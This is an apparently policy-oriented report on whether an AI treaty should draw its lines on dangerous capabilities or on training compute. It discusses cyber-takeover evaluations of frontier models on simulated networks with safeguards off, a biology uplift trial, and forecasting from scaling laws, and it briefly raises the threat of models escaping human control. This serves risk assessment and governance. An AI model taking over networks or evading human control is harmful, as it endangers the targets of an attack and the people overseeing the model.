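Anthropic's experience shows why wording alone is not enough. The company's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons applies to models that "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that this model and "many models already" would pass the threshold on a very literal reading. It decided that the model had not crossed the line and said it would probably revise the wording. A company can interpret its own rule, but rival governments would need a test that gives the same result whoever runs it.

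Anterola and colleagues developed such a test for cyberattacks. They started with a *threat scenario*, which specifies an attacker, a target and a method. In their scenario, a skilled criminal group breaks into a company's network and takes it over.

The next step is to find tasks that represent the scenario. Anterola and colleagues wanted tasks that current models had not mastered, that outsiders had checked, and that bore directly on the risk. They rejected Cybench, a popular set of hacking puzzles, because models already solved about 93% of it and its puzzles do not form a complete attack. They instead chose The Last Ones, a simulated company network from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which a full attack takes 32 steps.

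Testers then have to fix the *elicitation effort*. Anterola and colleagues would give each model 100 million tokens per attempt and the same supporting software. On this network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every attempt at 100 million tokens might succeed with more, so a threshold has to state a budget to be well defined.

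The *pass mark* is any complete attack. No model had completed one before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released that April, completed 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released the same month, completed 3 of 10 in AISI's first report and 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. Anterola and colleagues argue that the step from zero successes to one is harder to dispute than a specific success rate, such as 5%, because someone would have to justify choosing that rate.

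Finally, the test needs a *margin for error*, because a model's results vary from run to run. Anterola and colleagues would calculate a confidence interval for the success rate and count the line as crossed only if the lower end was above zero. They intend this to stop one lucky run from deciding the result, but with their method a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives an interval from about 0.3% to 45%.

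For a reservation, the opposite error is probably worse. By the same method, a model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 31%, so a treaty that relied on ten attempts could clear a model that succeeds one time in four. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, testers would need to see 59 failures in a row.

### Floors for cyberattack, biology and AI research

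Anterola and colleagues call their pass mark a floor because every company would have to observe it but could set a stricter rule. Crossing it would trigger stronger safeguards, not a ban. They set higher levels for models that discover vulnerabilities on their own and models that break into hardened targets from start to finish.

Anterola and colleagues also estimated the harm that a model at the level of Mythos Preview could do if anyone could use it. Starting from a worldwide cybercrime cost of about $500 billion a year, they calculated $67.9 billion in added harm. To bring this below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut the model's effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. These figures are rough. The $500 billion estimate has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the team chose many of the other inputs themselves. They also left out any benefit to defenders.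 For these reasons, they do not base the floor on the dollar figures.

In biology, they could not set a floor. Attempts at sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can measure how often they happen, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each, so one hard stage keeps the overall chance low. If planning succeeds half the time and a later stage succeeds one time in a hundred, a model that makes planning certain only doubles a very small probability.

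Most tests measure the early stages, where knowledge is the obstacle. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult laboratory questions, the best models in April 2026 scored about 52%, compared with about 22% for experts. There is much less evidence on the stages that depend on materials and practical skill. For those stages, Anterola and colleagues suggest a future floor based on expert estimates, which nobody has yet collected. It might apply if the estimates, with their uncertainty included, indicated a doubling of an attacker's chance of success. Anterola and colleagues also warn that laboratory automation and biological design tools are lowering the practical barriers, so a low estimate would not stay valid for long.

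For automated AI research, they use a general index, but they look at how fast the score rises instead of how high it is:

rate of progress = (new model's score − earlier model's score) ÷ time between their releases

A company crosses the floor if its rate of progress is at least five times a fixed historical trend over at least three months. The figure comes from the companies' own policies. OpenAI's threshold is five times the 2024 rate for several months, while Anthropic's is double the normal rate, measured over a year. Both amount to about 12 months of extra progress if "several months" means three. Anterola and colleagues chose the fivefold version because a company reaches it later, so all three companies should be able to accept it.

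Mythos Preview, for example, scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of about 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the historical rate of 16.4. A company that kept up this pace for a year would easily exceed Anthropic's doubling without reaching the common floor.

This floor would be difficult to use for a reservation. A fast rise in scores could come from more chips instead of automated research. The calculation also measures progress made before the new model was available to help. A company that crosses the floor already has the model that other countries would have wanted to prevent.

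### What the companies have committed to

The table summarises the thresholds of three leading companies, as Anterola and colleagues recorded them in July 2026.

| Company and date of policy | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | None | Lower: significant help to people with basic technical training. Higher: significant help to attackers, such as expert-backed teams, seeking weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Double the normal rate of progress, observed or expected, plausibly because of automation |
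| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help with major attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Enough help to attackers with low or medium resources to add expected harm "at severe scale" | AI progress "substantially accelerating" after use of the model |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: zero-days in many hardened systems, or novel attacks from start to finish | High: meaningful help to novices with known threats. Critical: expert creation of dangerous new threats, or the full process without humans | A generation of improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time, kept up for several months |

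OpenAI mostly defines its thresholds by a model's abilities, while Google DeepMind refers to added harm, so the same model can cross one company's threshold but not the other's. Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes the word "expected", so a forecast can be enough to meet it.

Differences between developers' capability thresholds have had practical effects. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity, added safeguards and restricted some of its abilities to trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated network, but it triggered no cyber threshold because Anthropic had dropped that category from its policy in February.

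A treaty could not simply copy its line from company policies. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Low scores are unsurprising in such a young field, and some policies have changed since. Company thresholds also mostly determine which safeguards a company adds before it continues. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by the evaluation group METR in which only 8 of 12 policies set any conditions for halting development.

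### The UK test on a simulated network

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of a much harder cyber test than The Last Ones. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the test network, Zero Energy, as a model of a company network whose security design experts had reviewed. The designers of The Last Ones had planted a route for the attacker to find, but Zero Energy was deliberately built without one, so a model had to discover its own way in. AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

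AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with an unrelated technical fault stopping its twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

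If the line were "can take over a network like this one unaided", these results would be enough to show that the model crosses it. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, the true success rate is very likely above 70%, which is high enough that the margin of error doesn't matter. The low cost also suggests that testers could afford the dozens of runs needed before concluding that a weaker model falls below the line. Switching off the safeguards was appropriate for a line on development, which concerns what a model can do if someone removes its restrictions, but it would be misleading for a decision about public release.

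A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, which made the test somewhat easier than planned. The network also had no security team watching it. AISI had noted in earlier work that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real company might have noticed the attack and cut it off.

It is less clear whether the models crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold, because the answer depends largely on what "hardened" means. After preliminary tests of Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. SecurityWeek reports that, in OpenAI's testing, Astra found two zero-days and combined several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI to test the model, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges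 based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but these results do not establish that Astra can break into many hardened critical systems, as the threshold requires. A treaty that used the word "hardened" would have to specify which defences a system needs to qualify.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

A cyber test can measure the whole attack because the attack takes place on computers, but biology requires someone to work with their hands. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested people using AI. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

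Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone, without written procedures, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and tended to get further through each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to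 2.62.

The trial shows that a high score on a written test does not necessarily mean a model will help a beginner in practice. It could not rule out that the models gave dangerous help. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were much lower, leaving too few successes to compare. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since newer models, better tools and more practised users might do better.

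Suppose a treaty drew its line at doubling a novice's chance of success. The largest trial of its kind could not show which side of the line the models fall on, because the range from 0.74 to 2.62 includes both no effect and more than a doubling. The models would therefore count as below the line if inspectors had the burden of demonstrating the ability, and above it if developers had the burden of ruling it out.

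Anthropic had already taken the second approach. In May 2025, it treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower biological threshold because it could not rule this out. Participants in the trial used Opus 4, among other models, a few weeks later. The trial does not prove Anthropic wrong, since the company had not said that the danger was certain. For a reservation, though, who bears the burden of proof may matter as much as how the threshold is worded.

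A trial like this is also slow. Two new models came out while Hong and colleagues were running theirs, and by the time they published the results in February 2026, companies had replaced most of the models in the trial. A written test or simulated network is much faster, but *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that any fixed test becomes less informative as models master its easier questions or learn its answers from their training data. Replacement tests are expensive because few experts can write questions that still challenge the best models. An authority would need to keep some of its tests secret and replace them regularly, while persuading governments that the line had not moved.

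### How well do capabilities track harm?

The main argument for a capability line, made by the Frontier Model Forum, is that it matches the danger more closely than a compute line does. If it works, a test for the dangerous ability gives the right answer for a model of any size, and it still applies when better methods reduce the compute a model needs. Capability is also easier to measure than risk, which requires estimating who will attack, how often and how successfully.

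A capability line can spare harmless models, but this advantage is smaller for general-purpose models because the line cannot separate a dangerous model's harmless uses from its harmful ones. A model that can break into networks is usually also very good at ordinary programming. If a treaty reserves the model because it can break into networks, everyone else also loses its help with programming.

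The Frontier Model Forum also calls capabilities an "indirect proxy for risk", because harm depends on how people use a system after its release. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model like Mythos Preview would add far more than $1 billion a year in harm with public access, but that the harm from the same model would be within an acceptable range if only its developer could use it. A model that finds security flaws can also help defenders fix them. When Anterola and colleagues assumed that AI defences cancelled 75% of the added harm from low-skilled attacks, their estimate of the total added harm fell from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

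This objection is strong against using capability alone to decide whether a company may release a model, but weaker against a reservation. Access controls and defences can change after training, and a thief or a later government may ignore the conditions under which a model once seemed safe. A line based on expected harm would let a developer build almost anything as long as it promised to keep the result secure, and other countries would have to rely on that security.

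Fewer steps also separate capability from harm if the feared outcome is loss of control. The ability to make weapons does damage only if someone chooses to use it, whereas a superintelligent system might cause harm without any human deciding that it should. Whether it would depends on its goals, which capability tests do not measure.

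## Can capabilities be known before training?

A capability test needs a model to test, but a reservation has to take effect before anyone trains that model. This is the main argument for drawing the line on inputs, and it is why Scher and colleagues settled for a compute limit although they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system". The argument has three premises:

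1. A reservation must apply before the forbidden model exists.
2. Nobody can predict a model's capabilities well enough at that stage.
3. A developer can plan its use of compute and declare it in advance.

If all three are true, the line has to rest on compute or another input. Most of the dispute is about the second premise.

### Timing and planning

Scher and colleagues give two reasons for stopping development before a dangerous model exists. If a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, an authority would have to control what everyone runs on their chips as well as what they train, which would take more invasive measures. A model that could automate AI research might find methods that need less hardware, which would weaken any limit on chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adds the risk of theft, since developers often learn what a model can do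 only after training it, when it could already be stolen.

An authority could instead let a developer finish a training run, then test the model and confiscate it if it exceeded the capability limit. This might be soon enough to prevent a danger that depends on wide access, such as a model helping novices make a pathogen. But the authority would have to be sure that the developer had kept no copy, and the developer would still know how to train another. If the model might escape human control, even testing it after training could be too late.

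The third premise is better supported. According to a recital in the European Union's AI Act, companies allocate compute well before a large run, so they can tell before training ends whether they will cross the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing it or learning that they will. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, governments would report every run above the monitored threshold before it starts, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. A developer can also stop a run at exactly the declared number of operations, but it has no comparable control over what the model learns.

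### What scaling laws predict

Developers can forecast a model's loss, or prediction error, very accurately. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no one can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

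Training compute is approximately 6 × N × D, which links this formula to a compute budget. For a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.86. Ten times as much compute, with the increase divided evenly between weights and data, lowers the loss to about 1.81. Other researchers have since revised the constants, so these figures are illustrative.

A loss of 1.86 means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 15.6%, using a geometric average. At 1.81, the probability is about 16.4%. A company can forecast this small improvement before it pays for training, but the forecast does not directly show whether the larger model can take over a corporate network.

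### Why skills are harder to predict

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of it concerns virology or software flaws, so a model can become much better at either subject with hardly any effect on the average. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially in their capabilities.

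Long tasks add another difficulty, because a small improvement at each step can cause a large change in the final result. A full attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network, takes 32 steps. If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, the chance of a full attack would be the chance of success at one step, multiplied by itself 32 times:

| Success at each step | Success at all 32 steps |
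|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 99% | 72% |

Real attackers can retry a failed step, so the actual curve is less extreme. Even so, a forecaster who put the chance of success at each step at 90% when it was really 95% would underestimate the whole attack's chance of success by more than a factor of five.

### GPT-4 and the dispute over sudden abilities

OpenAI published the best-known early forecasts in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. It accurately predicted the model's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models that had used at most a thousandth of the compute. For the HumanEval forecasts, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for most groups, though GPT-4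 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

OpenAI acknowledged that other abilities remained hard to predict. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of its outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this test, so extending the trend would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4, but it did very well.

Researchers were already arguing over how common such surprises were. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which models scored near chance until they reached a certain size, then improved sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how the tasks were scored. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, steady improvement looks like a sudden leap. When they gave partial credit,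 the improvement was often smooth.

Both sides of the dispute seem partly right. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) notes that a different way of scoring removes some jumps, while others persist. Giving partial credit for completed steps can warn evaluators that a model is approaching a full attack. But it doesn't establish when the full attack will succeed, which is what would matter for a treaty, because an attacker who has almost taken over a network does not yet control it.

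### Forecasting errors in recent studies

Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough as loss fell to fit a simple formula. On the rest, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Small differences in method also mattered. Two research groups had used ten of the same tasks, and their results showed clearly different trends on three of them. On one task, a trend was missing only because the models were too alike, so a leading company with more varied test models might do better. Lourie and colleagues think better techniques may eventually make such forecasts reliable.

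Forecasts improve when the models they are based on are closer in size to the target model. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used models trained with less compute to predict how often a model trained with more would solve problems on a benchmark. The forecasts were useful if the smaller models included some trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore need a model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, which it could afford. However, the result comes from one group of models on one benchmark.

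Another approach is to predict the best result anyone could achieve with a given amount of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 models to estimate a ceiling on each of six benchmarks, defined as the score that 98% of models stay below after post-training. To test the method, they estimated ceilings from one period's models and compared them with the next period's. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the ceiling was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On a difficult maths test, new models beat the old ceiling more often than predicted because post-training for maths kept improving.

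At 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues estimate a ceiling of 54% on the maths test and 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Drafters of a compute limit need forecasts like these. But Zhang and colleagues checked the ceilings only one period ahead, mostly about three months, and only for amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, while a reservation mainly concerns models larger than any that exist. Their definition also allows one model in fifty to exceed the ceiling, and those may be the models a treaty most needs to prevent.

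Forecasts for AI agents, which use tools to carry out long tasks, are more relevant to cyberattacks and automated research. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods by fitting them to older chat models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The best method used a model's release date to predict a general ability score, then converted that into a benchmark score. Its typical error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 10.5 when it started from training compute, probably because the release date also reflects better ways of building models. An authority can use a forecast based on the date for planning, but not to determine whether a particular run will cross the threshold, because the forecast describes what the leading companies will have by then.

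In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues used a similar method to forecast agents' scores for January 2026. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, they expected 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best available tools. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, fairly close to the higher forecast. On the hacking puzzles of Cybench, they expected 55% and 66%. By mid-2026, models were solving about 93%, which suggests the forecast was too low, even allowing for the extra months. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this could happen because their forecast left out the growing use of inference compute.

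The two SWE-Bench forecasts differ by 33 points, four times the typical error of the best method. Elicitation can therefore matter more than the choice of forecasting method. A developer could honestly predict that a planned model would stay below a capability threshold with ordinary tools, and another team could get the same model to exceed it with better tools.

### The Epoch index in November 2026

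The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a recent test of forecasting by trend. Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. It fitted a straight line to the models that set records up to June 2026 and calculated a range that should contain the next record 90% of the time.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The trend line gives a score of about 168 for that date, with a range from 164 to 174. The model scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, in *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), which is at the top of the range and about six points above the line, or five months ahead of the trend. About one record in twenty should land above the range by chance, so one such score doesn't prove that the trend has changed. It could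 also be an early sign of faster progress, and treaty drafters would not be able to tell which until more models came out.

The trend has changed before. Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning have improved by only 6 points a year. Extending that trend would give a score of about 146 in November 2026, but OpenAI's o3 scored roughly that in April 2025. The break was also hard to date. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI placed it in April 2024 and estimated 8 points a year before it and 15 after.

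Even an accurate forecast of the index can miss a large change in a particular skill. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5 on the index, within a point of the trend. But The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that it scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult maths problems. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had scored below 10%. Epoch AI has revised the test, so the two scores may not be fully comparable, but the gain is far too large for the revision to be the main explanation. A government watching the index would have seen nothing unusual even if the skill had been finding software flaws.

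A high index score can also overstate a specific ability. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Rules that already rely on forecasts

Inaccurate forecasts can still be useful in a rule that allows for mistakes. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The threshold allows this because it covers expected as well as observed progress.

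Anthropic was applying its own rule to itself, with access to its own records, and was free to be cautious. Under a reservation, the same admission would oblige a company to give up its most valuable work. The company would have a strong incentive to predict slower progress, and a rival government would struggle to prove the prediction wrong.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, also calls for forecasts. Signatories sort serious risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. They may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and they must explain their assumptions. The estimates help companies and regulators prepare, and permission to train a model doesn't depend on them, so an error of six months is tolerable.

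US biosafety policy gives forecasts more power. A 2024 federal policy covers research that is "reasonably anticipated" to produce certain dangerous results, such as a virus that spreads more easily between people. A result meets this standard if experts in the field would generally expect it with more than a trivial likelihood. They don't have to be confident that it will happen, but a technically possible result that is very unlikely doesn't count. The researcher makes the first assessment and the institution reviews it. For the most dangerous category, the federal agency funding the work must also approve it before it begins. A May 2025 executive order directed officials to revise or replace the policy, partly to make enforcement stricter.

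Biologists can also be badly surprised by their results. In 2001, Australian researchers reported that they had added a gene to the mousepox virus, hoping to make mice infertile. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and even some vaccinated ones. A rule based on expected results would probably not have covered the experiment, although it would cover a repeat now that the result is known.

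*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that companies first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment with evidence of the capabilities they expect, and eventually they might need approval, as researchers do for some high-risk biological experiments.

The biological standard works because it separates a small number of experiments from the rest. A virologist usually makes a specific change to a known organism, and other virologists can judge what the change is likely to do. A frontier AI developer, however, is trying to improve almost every ability at once. If experts were asked whether the next model had more than a trivial chance of gaining a dangerous ability, they would probably say yes every time, basing their answer largely on the size of the training run. The capability forecast would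 then function as a compute limit applied by an expert committee.

### Testing during training

A supporter of capability lines can reply that regulators could enforce them without predicting what the finished model will be able to do. Developers save a copy of a model, called a *checkpoint*, at regular intervals during training. Inspectors could test each checkpoint and stop the run when the model came close to the line.

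Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, took this approach. It required tests each time effective compute rose fourfold, and the tests were meant to give warning with a sixfold margin. In a 100-day run at constant speed, the last fourfold increase starts on day 25, so an international authority would probably want more frequent tests. If it tested the model every day, consecutive checkpoints near the end would differ by only about 1% in compute.

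Predicting how a model will perform after another day of training is much easier than predicting its performance from models a hundredth of its size. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a system that forecasts a model's later scores from its earlier scores in training. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula, and it also worked on kinds of models and tasks it had not seen. Testing checkpoints therefore considerably weakens the second premise for abilities that appear gradually during pre-training.

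Tests of unfinished models are less informative about abilities that appear in post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that base models already came close to the ceiling on tests of knowledge but fell well short of it on tests of maths and following instructions. Testing an unfinished model might therefore reveal its knowledge of viruses but give little sign of how well it could plan an attack on a network. To measure that ability, testers would have to post-train the checkpoint themselves. This takes time, and if the resulting model exceeds the treaty's capability limit, the testers will have created a model that the treaty forbids.

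Some tests also take too long to run at every checkpoint. One of OpenAI's models took control of AISI's hardest network in a little over five hours, and testers can run many attempts in parallel, so a cyber test could fit into a few days. The laboratory trial with 153 novices took eight weeks. A developer that waited for a trial like that at each checkpoint would spend more time testing than training, and one that kept training might be far past the capability threshold when the results arrived.

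Even a fast and accurate test leaves a problem specific to reservation. Suppose a government stops a 100-day run on day 90 because the model is approaching the line. It still has the chips, the code, the data and most of the model, and it could finish the run in ten days if it left the treaty. Every country that followed the rule could end up in the same position. A limit on compute or equipment can keep countries further from the line, because it applies before they make most of the investment.

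Scher and colleagues supplement their compute limits with checkpoint tests. Their technical body could demand checkpoints from any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour. The tests would catch models that were unexpectedly capable for their size, but a good result would not entitle anyone to continue past 10^24 FLOP.

### A compute limit also needs a forecast

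Supporters of input-based limits tend to overlook that proposing a limit of 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP means predicting what models of that size will be able to do. If nobody can make such predictions, the second premise undermines compute limits as well.

Capability lines and compute limits require different forecasts, however. A capability line requires a new forecast for each training run, and the developer and the authority may disagree about every one. These forecasts must cover particular dangerous abilities, which are the hardest to predict. A compute limit requires a single estimate of the most that anyone could do with a given amount of compute. Drafters can make this estimate before the treaty takes effect and add a margin for error. They need to know only that a model trained within the limit will stay below a dangerous level of capability, not exactly what it will be able to do.

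The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make this estimate easier by limiting training runs above the monitored threshold to an approved list of methods. Zhang and colleagues warn that a new type of training method or model design could raise their ceilings without more compute. If developers kept to approved methods, new models would more closely resemble those forecasters had already studied. However, the list would itself need inspection and would stop developers from using better techniques for harmless purposes.

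A margin also has a drawback, which grows as the forecast becomes less certain. The limit set by Scher and colleagues would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who thinks the danger begins at 10^27 would conclude that the treaty bans useful models across a thousandfold range of compute for no benefit. Current forecasting methods cannot show which side is right.

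## How well does compute stand for capability, and for how long?

A compute limit can hold back capability only if two conditions hold. First, models trained with less compute must generally be less capable than others of the same period. Second, the compute needed for a given capability must not fall so fast that a safe limit soon becomes unsafe. The first condition holds fairly well, though less well than before 2025. The second will probably fail within a few years unless training methods start to improve more slowly.

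### The biggest runs and the best models

For several years, the best language models were also the ones with the most training compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites an index of general capability that rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points.

Epoch AI tested how closely benchmark scores follow training compute. It took models with known compute, hid the figure for one at a time and estimated it from benchmark scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the largest Llama 3 model, the estimate was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the true figure was 3.8 × 10^25. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was almost five times too high. These errors are small compared with the thousandfold range of proposed limits. However, Epoch AI compared only models with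 similarly efficient training and left out reasoning models, so the result shows only that compute is a good guide within one generation of methods. Epoch AI also used this technique to fill gaps in its data. Its compute figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, comes from the model's scores, so it can't be used as evidence that scores follow compute.

Training compute became a weaker guide to capability in 2025. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news site Transformer, evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.5, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that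 it does better on a range of benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because doing the same with a larger one would have taken more time and compute. Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5. The comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included.

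For 2026, the evidence is thin because the leading companies rarely publish the training compute of their models. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) called on them in December to do so. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, estimates about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a run that probably produced Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. A comment on another LessWrong post, *My picture of the present in AI*, reaches the same figure for an earlier Mythos model from the size of companies' clusters in late 2025. The comment assumes chips equal to 200,000 H100s, running for three months at 40% of their top 8-bit speed.

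backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, reports a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. These models include some that advanced the frontier. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models.

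The best models of 2026 may still come from the largest runs. But some of that year's frontier models used at most a fifth of the compute of Grok 4, a 2025 model. If Anthropic counts compute as California's SB 53 does, most of its 2026 models fall outside that law's definition of a frontier model, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those models also used at most a tenth of the compute at which *A Narrow Path* would forbid training.

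### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers express algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed for a given capability, as a multiplier:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

If a new method gives the same result with a third of the compute, the efficiency gain is 3, and a run of 10^24 FLOP with the new method matches a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP with the old one. The term "efficiency gain" is a little misleading because it includes gains from better data.

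The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and started from the formula by Hoffmann and colleagues that predicts loss from the number of weights, N, and training tokens, D. They then replaced N and D with quantities that grow over time:

effective weights = N × e^(a × years)

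effective data = D × e^(b × years)

The constants a and b measure how quickly each weight and each token becomes more useful. Ho and colleagues chose the values that best fitted the 231 results. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add together. For example, if weights and data each became twice as useful every 16 months, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months. Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 14, which means the compute needed falls to roughly a third each year. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to better performance than growth in efficiency.

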